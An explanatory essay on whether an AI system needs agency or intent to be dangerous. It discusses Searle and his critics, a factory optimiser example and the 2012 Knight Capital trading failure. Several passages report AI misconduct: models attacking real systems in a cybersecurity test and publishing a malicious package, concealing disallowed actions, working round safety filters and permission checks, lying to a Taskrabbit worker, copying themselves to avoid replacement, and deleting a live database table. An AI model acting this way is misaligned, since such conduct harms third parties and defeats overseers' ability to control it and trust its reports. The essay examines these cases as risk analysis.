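# Does an AI System Need Agency or Intent to Be Dangerous?

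## What the dispute is about

Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs agency or intent to be dangerous. Some critics hold that computer programs have no goals, motives or malice of their own, so warnings about dangerous AI rest on a confusion. The philosopher John Searle, for example, claimed that machines without minds are no threat. Those who disagree usually reply that harm comes from what a system does and what its actions affect, so a system capable of harm is dangerous whatever its inner nature. They often cite the financial crisis of 2008, which nobody intended. Others treat agency as central. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio regards it as the main source of danger and proposes building AI without it.

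*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute Brookings, gives a current version of the reply. It contrasts HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its spaceship's crew to protect its mission, with Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films that attacks humanity to preserve itself. The essay argues that the real danger lies in HAL's obedience, which it compares to that of the folk-tale genie who grants a wish as spoken and not as meant: "The genie isn't malicious. It's literal." On this view, people who wait for machines to become conscious before worrying will overlook harm that unconscious machines already cause.

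The essay's examples are uneven, since trading algorithms and YouTube's recommendations are products in use, while the drones that cut their own communication links come from simulations. Its premise that all current AI systems pursue their goals "with relentless efficiency" is also overstated. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, training a system with rewards does not establish that it maximises reward once in use. However, the reply does not need that premise.

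### Agency, intent, malice and consciousness

Agency in the thin sense is behaviour that steers towards an outcome and adjusts to obstacles. A thermostat is about the simplest case. If someone opens a window in cold weather, it runs the heating longer. A guided missile has more agency in this sense because it changes course when its target does. This does not imply that the missile experiences anything or really wants to hit the target.

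Agency in the thick sense is the capacity to set one's own goals and act for one's own reasons. A burglar has this capacity because he chose to steal, could explain why, and might have chosen something else. He also has intent, which means acting to bring about a particular result, as when he breaks a window to get in. Malice is a narrower kind of intent, in which the aim is the harm itself. Many burglars have no malice, since the householder's distress is a by-product of the theft, but a burglar who stays behind to slash the sofa out of spite does have it.

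To be conscious is to have experiences. A dog is conscious because it feels a thorn in its paw, and it has a simple kind of intent because it digs under a fence to get out. Few people would say that it feels malice or weighs reasons before choosing its goals, but it can still bite a child. A missile has neither consciousness nor intent, and it is deadlier than a dog.

People still talk of a missile "trying" to reach its target, and chess players say a program "wants" their queen. This is as-if description, in which people describe a system as though it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour, without claiming that it has them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of it. As-if description is often the only convenient way to talk about AI systems, but it makes it easy to mistake agency in the thin sense for agency in the thick sense.

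Thin agency comes in degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that raise it:

- how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- how directly it affects the world, without a person in between
- how far it acts as if somebody had designed it for a measurable objective
- how far it plans, making decisions that depend on one another over a long period

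A search engine has less agency by this standard than a program that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from consciousness and from autonomy, which is roughly the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous but do not count as agents here, because they work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

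In the industry, "AI agent" means a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more) that takes actions through software tools in a loop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, found no agreed definition and counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. Such a system may have a good deal of thin agency or hardly any, so the term does not settle the dispute.

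### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the reply to the critics runs as follows.

1. Harm is an effect on the world: a death, an emptied bank account, a hospital without power.
2. A system's effects come from its outputs (words, trades, commands) and from what those outputs reach.
3. Two systems that produce the same outputs in the same setting therefore do the same harm.
4. One of the two could have intentions while the other has none.
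5. So neither intent nor malice is necessary for danger.

Suppose two programs can operate a power company's switches, and both send the command that blacks out a city. The blackout is the same even though one program sent the command in order to cause it and the other was responding to a faulty sensor reading.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain more formally how harm can arise without hostility. Let V(a) be the expected value of taking action a and then carrying on, by whatever criterion describes the system's choices. The criterion favours a over b when V(a) > V(b). If V leaves out the people whom action a would hurt, their injuries do not affect the comparison, so the criterion can favour a without any hatred of them. Instrumental goals, which are pursued because they help with another goal, arise in the same way. For example, more computing power can raise V even if V assigns no value to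 computing power itself. They caution that an incentive in a model of a system does not show that the trained system will act on it, or that it would succeed if it did.

The argument shows that an AI system can be dangerous without intent, but it leaves open whether intent makes harm more likely. It might, because someone who intends harm can look for a way around an obstacle, as a burglar tries the back door after finding the front locked. The argument also covers only harm that a system does to others. If an AI system could suffer, mistreating it would be a different kind of harm, which Brookings treats as a separate debate.

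### Why inner workings still matter

The conclusion so far is only that danger requires neither intent nor malice. This does not make a system's inner nature irrelevant to judging how dangerous it is, though readers often conclude that it does, and Brookings comes close to saying so when it writes that the consciousness question "becomes academic when the results are the same". Someone deciding whether to release a system has only a sample of its outputs and has to infer the rest.

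*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for language models in use. If n queries have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one such output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If every probability is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, but over 10 million queries at least one is practically certain.

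Jones and colleagues narrow this gap by measuring how probable a harmful output is for each query, instead of only recording whether one appeared, then extrapolating from the riskiest queries in the sample. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful, but it assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, so it offers little protection against a system that behaves differently in use than it did under test.

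A system doesn't need a mind to behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An engineer who read the code would have predicted the cars' emissions on the road better than one who measured the exhaust during a test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a completely unconscious AI system could pose risks if it can tell when people are overseeing it and adapt its behaviour. Nobody observes all of a system's outputs, so its inner workings still matter as evidence about the unobserved ones.

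Anthropic revised one of its own judgements for this reason. In 2026 it found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew such claims as too strong because they rested only on what the models had written in their reasoning.

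Anthropic's researchers then edited the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points within the recorded run. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that its written statements did not always match its internal state. This matters for the forecast, since a model that attacks only because it has mistaken a real target for a dummy should stop when corrected, while a model that discounts corrections may carry on. The original record of actions is consistent with either explanation. Anthropic was investigating its own product and by its own account has only thin evidence about the model's internal state. Its tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe.

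All this concerns how a system works, and says little about whether it has experiences. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), however, presents provably non-conscious AI as safer. An AI that believed itself conscious, or whose makers believed it was, might conclude that its own welfare outweighs everyone else's (philosophers call such a being a utility monster) and that it is morally right to favour itself, even if people die as a result. This argument seems to depend mostly on belief, since a non-conscious system that falsely believed itself conscious would raise the same worry. The remedy also requires proving that a system is not conscious, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats consciousness as unmeasurable.

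### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Danger also depends on where a system runs. Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, describe risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard, in their account, is a capacity to cause harm that comes from the system's own attributes. Exposure is the context in which the system runs and how much it could affect. Vulnerability depends on how well prepared people are to avoid or limit the damage.

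Suppose an AI agent has a hazardous flaw: once in 100,000 runs, it deletes a customer database that nobody asked it to touch. At 10 million runs a day, all with permission to delete, it destroys 100 databases a day. The harm to each firm depends on its vulnerability. A firm with last night's backup loses a few hours of work, while a firm without one may lose its business. If the same model runs without permission to delete, it still issues the command 100 times a day, but none of the commands takes effect.

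Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model, reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them.

The arithmetic assumes that the system cannot get round the missing permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 records rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and still rarer ones in which it launched helper programs with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. They served the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal. Thin agency matters to danger here because behaviour that adjusts to obstacles can also adjust to safeguards.

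In 2023, Matteucci and colleagues rated several systems for agent-like behaviour, planning and strategic awareness, a cluster of traits they call intrinsically dangerous. They rated Tesla's driving software "none/low" and Gato, a general-purpose research model, "high". They deliberately left out systems that score low but become hazardous in the wrong setting, such as a car that fails to brake. Their ratings therefore cover only one source of hazard and cannot replace a judgement of risk.

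### Autonomy belongs to the whole deployment

Deployment is the setting in which a system runs, including its tools, permissions, users, scale and safeguards. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an AI agent into the model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools, and its environment, which includes files and websites. A model without tools can read an expense receipt but cannot file it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), but Anthropic released them with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted users.

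Autonomy also depends on these arrangements. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic calls it "not a fixed property of a model", since it is shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design. A developer has some interest in spreading responsibility this way, but the usage data support the claim. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, without a jump at each new model release. New users let the program act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

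Developers can therefore choose a level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats this choice as a design decision separable from a system's capabilities and surroundings, and proposes certificates that cap the level at which an agent may run. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests, which measure what a system can do rather than how much freedom someone has given it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds limits on the data and systems an agent may reach. It calls this reach "agency", which in the terms above is a feature of deployment.

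Anthropic studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that AI agents take through software. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls and tended somewhat to overestimate human involvement.

### Danger, intent and blame

Much of the dispute treats three questions as one: whether a system is dangerous, whether it intends anything, and who is to blame. A burglar is usually dangerous, intends to steal, and is to blame, which may be why people expect the three to go together in machines. But a burglar in a locked cell may still intend to steal while posing little danger to anyone's house, and a missile in flight is dangerous but intends nothing, and any blame falls on people. Judging danger means forecasting harm in a given setting. Judging intent means examining how the system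 produces its behaviour, and judging blame means asking what people owed to one another and failed to do.

Critics who call AI agency a myth often fear that describing machines as acting will obscure the responsibility of the companies that built them. Chan and colleagues share this fear but still use the word "agency". An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so recognising that a system acts need not excuse its owner.

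Matteucci and colleagues divide AI harms into categories that involve different aims. In an accident, the system does not work as intended. In misuse, it may work perfectly for an operator who wants to hurt somebody. In structural harm, the system works as intended and the operator means no harm, but the interaction between the system and the world still causes harm. The extreme case is systemic risk, in which many parts, each working as designed, together cause the whole to collapse.

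These matters can be separated by asking, in each case, what acted, whose aim the action served, what allowed the harm, and what would have prevented it. In the Mythos 5 incident, an AI agent acted to complete an exercise set by Anthropic and its testing partner, which was to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. An internet connection left open by mistake allowed the harm, and the test ran without the safeguards of the released products. Anthropic believes that isolating the test from the internet, as planned, would have prevented the harm.

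## Searle's claim that machines without minds are no threat

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known case for the critics in October 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. Bostrom, then at Oxford, had warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle answered that computers have no motives, so they could never set out to destroy anyone. Most of those who replied argued that the danger doesn't depend on whether computers have motives.

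### Searle's premises

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. What a computer does counts as computation only because people interpret it that way.
2. Real beliefs and desires do not depend on anyone's interpretation, so running a program cannot give a machine any.
3. A malicious motive has to be real to be a danger.
4. Therefore computers will not rise up and kill us "all by themselves".

Searle distinguishes things that exist whatever people think from things that exist only because people treat them in a certain way. The Hedgehog Review (2014) gives mountains as an example of the first and money as an example of the second. If everyone forgot about money, banknotes would still be paper but no longer money. Searle puts machine computation in the second group. In a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]*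 (2017), he writes that he really computes when he adds 2 and 2, while his pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that people can read as a sum.

He gets from there to the absence of beliefs and desires through the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with instructions for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. People outside push questions through a slot and get sensible replies, but the man understands none of it. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand them either. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he treats it as a simple truth of logic that rules for arranging symbols (syntax) are not enough to give them meaning (semantics).

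The philosopher John Preston explains how this connects with the pocket calculator. For Searle, computation consists of syntax, and syntax exists only relative to an observer. What a mental state means does not depend on an observer, so no amount of computation can produce meaning. A desire has to be about something, such as water or revenge, so a machine whose symbols mean nothing to it has no desires. One commenter in a 2022 forum thread, *Searle vs Bostrom*, objected that Searle compares human thought with a laptop spell-checker and then draws a conclusion about every possible computer.

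Searle thinks a conscious machine would need whatever powers allow a brain to cause consciousness, but he does not claim that only flesh can think. In a letter to The New York Review of Books about a 1990 article, he denied ever holding that a computer lacks consciousness because it consists of transistors. He compares an artificial heart, which pumps blood, with a computer model of a heart, which doesn't, however accurate it is. An artificial brain would likewise have to produce consciousness and not merely simulate it, and he admits that nobody knows how much of the brain's biochemistry this would take. His reassurance therefore applies to computers that run programs, but not to every machine that engineers might build.

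Searle's argument is weakest where it deals with malice. He accepts that behaviour is enough for many purposes, since nobody minds whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. He is also right that anyone who fears a maliciously motivated superintelligence has to suppose that the malice is real, but it follows only that computers will not kill people out of malice. An autopilot could still crash a plane without being conscious. To conclude that computers are "not a real danger", Searle also has to assume that a computer could not kill people on its own in any other way, and he gives no argument for this.

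### Brooks's version

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar conclusion in a blog post titled "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". He argues that machines with minds are a very long way off, not that they are impossible. He thinks people worry because they mistake real progress in one part of AI for progress towards "sentient volitional intelligence", a machine with feelings and a will. He notes that people had winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped, but the researchers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and that robots using it would be useful tools.

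MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* is a reply to both men from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. It points out that Brooks is inconsistent when he says that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but tells everyone to relax because it is so far away. It also corrects Searle's description of Bostrom as warning of an "impending apocalypse". In a 2013 survey of leading AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2050, and Bostrom thought the researchers had put too little weight on later dates.

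Brooks shares Searle's assumption that a dangerous machine would need a will of its own, and that assumption matters more than the date. AI systems have since learned to write software and hold long conversations, and nobody had to establish first whether they have even a lizard's intentionality. Something can also be both a tool and a threat, as a chainsaw is.

### Granting Searle the point about minds

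Bostrom had already set the question of consciousness aside. He defines superintelligence by how well a system performs and says the definition is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he also makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality". He thinks it could, contrary to Searle, but that the question seems irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI notes that Searle mentions neither passage.

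Searle's own example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows why Bostrom could leave the question open. Kasparov lost even though Deep Blue, according to Searle, was not conscious of its queen or of anything else and so did not literally play chess. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush him. He would care more about which positions the machine tends to bring about, and how good it is at doing so, than about whether it meets the definition of a chess player. Similarly, learning that bears are conscious might change how people ought to treat them, but it would probably not change the safety advice for campers.

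In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström provisionally accepts the Chinese room argument to test Searle's conclusion. Searle has admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all of a person's outward behaviour. The program would then contain structures that do the work of the person's beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls z-beliefs and z-desires, with "z" for zombie. A person can form a new desire, such as for Manchester United to win the league or for humanity to die out, so the program can form the matching z-desire. Searle has to accept this or take back his admission.

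For readers who find the duplicate far-fetched, Häggström turns to ordinary chess programs. Such a program looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. The scores depend on a set of weights, which the program adjusts by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that seem to win. Suppose the weight for having both rooks on the c-file (the third column of the board) alongside a certain pawn structure starts at zero and settles at 0.4 of a pawn. The program will then tend to put its rooks there unless another move offers more than 0.4 of a pawn. It has a z-desire that no programmer wrote into it, and its opponent has to deal with the rooks as if the desire were real.

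Häggström then asks why a far more capable machine tasked with making paperclips, Bostrom's favourite example, could not form a z-desire to remove the people who might switch it off. The chess program shows that software can acquire an aim nobody gave it and pursue that aim effectively, which Searle's argument seems to rule out. But all its z-desires concern the board, and it has never tried to unplug its opponent, so the example only partly answers his question. Whether greater capability brings wider aims is a separate dispute, which matters most for Bengio's proposal to build AI without agency.

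Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, makes the objection more bluntly. Searle had written that anyone building an artificial brain should care about its inner processes and not its external behaviour. Hibbard replies that Searle has this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. This is a little unfair, since Searle was discussing how to build a mind and not how to judge a risk. Hibbard's examples are more useful. One is a computer that changes the source of the approval it is supposed to earn. A program scored on user satisfaction can raise its score by serving users better or by making them easier to satisfy, and the second requires no ill will. Hibbard also expects people to use very capable machines against one another and to grow careless as they compete.

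### A factory that counts only units

In a reply to Brooks and others, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He means decisions that score well on an objective, which a person has presumably chosen. If a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the result.

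Take a factory with two ways of making its product. The clean process makes 10 units an hour. The dirty process makes 11 units an hour and 50 kg of toxic waste. Let d be the number of hours a day that the factory runs the dirty process. Over 24 hours it makes

10(24 − d) + 11d = 240 + d units

and 50d kg of waste. Each dirty hour adds one unit, so an optimiser with instructions to count only units will choose d = 24. It makes 264 units and 1,200 kg of waste a day, where the clean process would have made 240 units and no waste. It would choose the same if the dirty process made 10.01 units an hour and 5,000 kg of waste, because any gain in units outweighs any amount of something it doesn't count.

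The optimiser has no hostility towards the people downstream, and it would use the clean process if that were faster. It pushes the neglected variable to a harmful extreme only when protecting that variable would reduce what it is optimising for, which is presumably why Russell writes "often" and not "always". A more capable optimiser is more likely to run into such cases, since it can search through more ways of making the product, including some that no engineer has thought of and nobody has forbidden.

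The repair is easy in this factory. Suppose the owner subtracts p units from the score for every kilogram of waste. The score becomes 240 + (1 − 50p)d, so the optimiser switches to the clean process only when p is above 0.02. If the owner sets a limit of 100 kg a day, the optimiser runs the dirty process for two hours, which uses up the whole allowance. These repairs work because somebody has already thought of waste. Russell worries that human values are very hard to pin down, so the list of things to count will probably never be complete.

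The factory's optimiser has an explicit objective, whereas training gives a language model habits that may or may not amount to pursuing one. Russell also makes the more contested claim that any sufficiently capable system will have continued existence and the acquisition of resources as instrumental goals.

### What survives of Searle's argument

Searle is right that "malicious" may be the wrong word. The optimiser stops polluting when its owner penalises waste heavily enough, whereas a manager who wanted to poison the river would look for another way to do it. Someone who mistakes indifference for malice will therefore prepare for the wrong problem, perhaps by guarding against revenge when they need to correct the objective. But Bostrom did not rely on malice. MIRI compares his scenario to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction by being better at getting food.

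Searle also finds it "easy to imagine" people programming robots to kill every human they recognise. He contrasts these robots with computers that decide to kill for reasons of their own, which he thinks impossible. The factory fits neither description. It poisoned the river without being told to, but Searle's phrase "all by themselves" does not cover it, because a person told it to make units. Bostrom and Russell worry mostly about cases like this, in which people supply the objective and the machine finds a harmful way of meeting it.

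The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote the other book under review, agrees with Searle that machines lack minds but still worries about them. In a letter of protest, he wrote that digital systems cannot think or know anything and are no cleverer than a toaster, yet they outperform people at more and more tasks. He sees the pressing problem as what the environments people build allow these systems to do. Searle's printed reply addresses Floridi's theory of information and his reading of the mathematician Alan Turing, but not this point.

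Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the piece in The Hedgehog Review, largely accepts that computers have no inner life but is not reassured. He thinks the greater danger is already here, because people treat computers as though they had beliefs and desires. He also questions the comparison with the heart. An artificial heart pumps like a real one but does not skip a beat in terror, so it duplicates the original in only one respect. But the pumping is what matters to the patient, just as a machine's behavior is what matters to the people it might harm.

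### Where goal-like behaviour comes from

More recent critics have mostly dropped Searle's claim about observers and asked where an AI system's apparent goals come from. In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Fortnow says they admit that AI has no wants of its own and claim only that people can reason about it as though it did, but then treat it as acting in its own interest. He prefers to think of a computer as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a device that follows simple instructions, with no wants of its own. If an AI system seems to pursue a goal, he writes, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

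Fortnow may be right about the origin of the behaviour, but that does not make it harmless. A guard dog's readiness to bite also comes from its breeding and training, and the dog can still be dangerous. Fortnow argues that a program can baffle people without being an agent, and he cites Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. But if nobody can generally predict what a program will do from its instructions, knowing that it only follows instructions is little assurance that it is safe. One of his readers asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, computation can evidently produce something that at least looks very much like desire.

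Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, finds that the apparent goals in two famous stories came from the researchers. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on Taskrabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told him it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has repeated this as evidence that AI can manipulate people. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it of the task when it lost track. In the second story, a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. The transcripts Quanta cites, from the testing group Apollo Research, show that the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal at all cost because "nothing else matters".

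This correction is useful because if a model behaves this way only under such orders, it will do so much less often in ordinary use. But users also give extreme or careless orders, and nobody had told GPT-4 to invent a vision impairment. Quanta explains the lie as the most likely excuse, given how often blind people complain about captchas online, but the worker still believed it.

### Whether a machine could want to survive

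Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. His claim is close to Russell's contested one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answers that intelligence does not work like that, since a person sent to get coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them.

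Mitchell's example shows that an intelligent agent need not pursue a task without limit, but not that instrumental goals are rare. The person in it will pick up her wallet and walk round a closed road to get coffee. She goes no further partly because she cares about many other things, and a machine might not have the same restraint.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes a different objection in the same essay. He thinks only a system whose existence is precarious can care about surviving. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but overheats when it uses them. Such a robot might ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, because what it writes doesn't affect whether it continues to exist.

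In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry reaches a similar view from evolution. He argues that an evolved creature's "goals" are persistent drives that serve its own survival, while a digital system's are narrow targets that depend on context. He draws the same distinction for deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread because the trick works. A deployed language model gains nothing when someone believes its false statement, so Boudry calls this only the appearance of deception.

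Boudry's argument is stronger than Searle's because it implies something about how AI systems will behave. If a drive to survive comes only from natural selection, then systems that people select for usefulness should not resist being switched off just to survive. They might still resist, as Hinton argues, because they cannot finish a task once they are off. Boudry also quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects a superintelligent AI to sit and wait for input. But people do give these systems input, and increasingly let them work alone for long stretches. One reader replied to Boudry by citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

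### Agreement about harm, disagreement about goals

None of these critics thinks AI is harmless. Fortnow worries that people will misuse it or trust it too much. Mitchell told Quanta that if people give these systems access to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". Boudry says even the appearance of deception can be worrying. He also points out that a virus can do plenty of damage even if it doesn't want to kill anyone, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves. These critics disagree with Bostrom's side mostly about how great the harm could be and whether machines or the people who use them are more likely to cause it.

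People who study AI risks have the same disagreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. One risk was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", in which 125 of the experts claimed expertise. A summary of the comments included the objection that AI has no true goals and that any harm it does stems from "human values imprinted into the model".

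One expert replied that Searle's claim relies on far too human a view of agency. The expert described a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, apparently while following a checklist it had written for a task a person gave it. A small company might lose thousands of dollars this way, but the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem. The expert chose to call the deletion a goal of the AI, even though the AI did not form that goal as a person would. Another participant expected trouble from a growing number of narrow systems that each optimise one thing, such as profit or the time users spend on a website. This is close to Russell's point about variables left out of a system's objective.

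On average, the experts put the chance of this risk causing a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 9% if they took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk tend to give higher estimates than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that their experts disagreed more about this risk than about many others. The figures also don't show how many of the experts think AI has goals. The definition they were rating included faults that people introduce during design, such as reward hacking, where a system scores well on a task's measure in a way its designers did not want, so an expert who agreed with Searle about minds could still have rated the risk highly.

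## Knight Capital, 2012: a simple program that lost a firm's money in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, trading software nearly bankrupted the American broker Knight Capital. About 45 minutes of its trading cost the firm more than $460 million. The software could not learn and had no model of the world or goal in any useful sense. It is therefore a cleaner test of whether a system needs goals to be dangerous than a language model, since people can argue about whether a language model has goals. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

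### How the program failed

Knight handled about 10% of trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its main systems, SMARS, took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges and other trading venues. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100 shares each.

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account that draws on insiders, traders had used it to keep an order standing at a fixed price, renewing the order whenever somebody traded against it. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the function once the original order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have traded without limit if switched on, but it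 stayed off for seven years.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg. The code also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, so that "yes" would now switch on the new function instead of the old one. Installation began on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. (The insider account differs here. It gives the number of servers as ten and blames an installation script that reported success after failing to reach one of them.)

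When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which began sending orders and did not stop. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS. Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. This made the problem worse, because orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", which now switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

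While processing 212 customer orders, the faulty code sent millions of orders to the market, according to the SEC. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy.

Knight lost its money on these positions, and its own trading had distorted their prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares from Knight at a discount (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With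 No ‘Off’ Switch*). Knight first put the loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million, or roughly 7% of the value of the positions. The following Monday it announced that investors would invest $400 million for control of 73% of the company (The Daily Beast, 2012, *How Wall Street Computers Almost Killed Knight Trading*).

### What the deployment contributed

The defective code was on servers connected to the stock market for seven years without harming anyone, because no order activated it. The defect made the code hazardous, but it could cause losses only because Knight had connected it to the market. On a machine with no connection, it could have run all day without any of its orders reaching the market.

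The error was expensive because Knight's software traded so fast. It made about 1,500 trades a second, each adding an average of about $1,660 to the unwanted positions. A clerk following the same faulty instructions by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have made 270 trades in 45 minutes. Those trades would have created about $450,000 in unwanted positions, and a 7% loss on them would have been about $31,000.

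The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule that Knight later broke, had described this danger less than two years earlier. It gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule therefore requires brokers to have automatic checks that block bad orders before they reach the market. It applies whether the cause is "a computer or human error, or a malicious act", so brokers must install the same checks regardless of any intentions the program might have.

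Knight had checks at earlier stages but almost none at the point where SMARS sent orders out. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an enforced limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. Knight knew how to build such a control, since it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

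Knight instead relied on people watching a screen. The monitoring program showed positions but not their limits, so they had to remember the limits themselves. The program sent no alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

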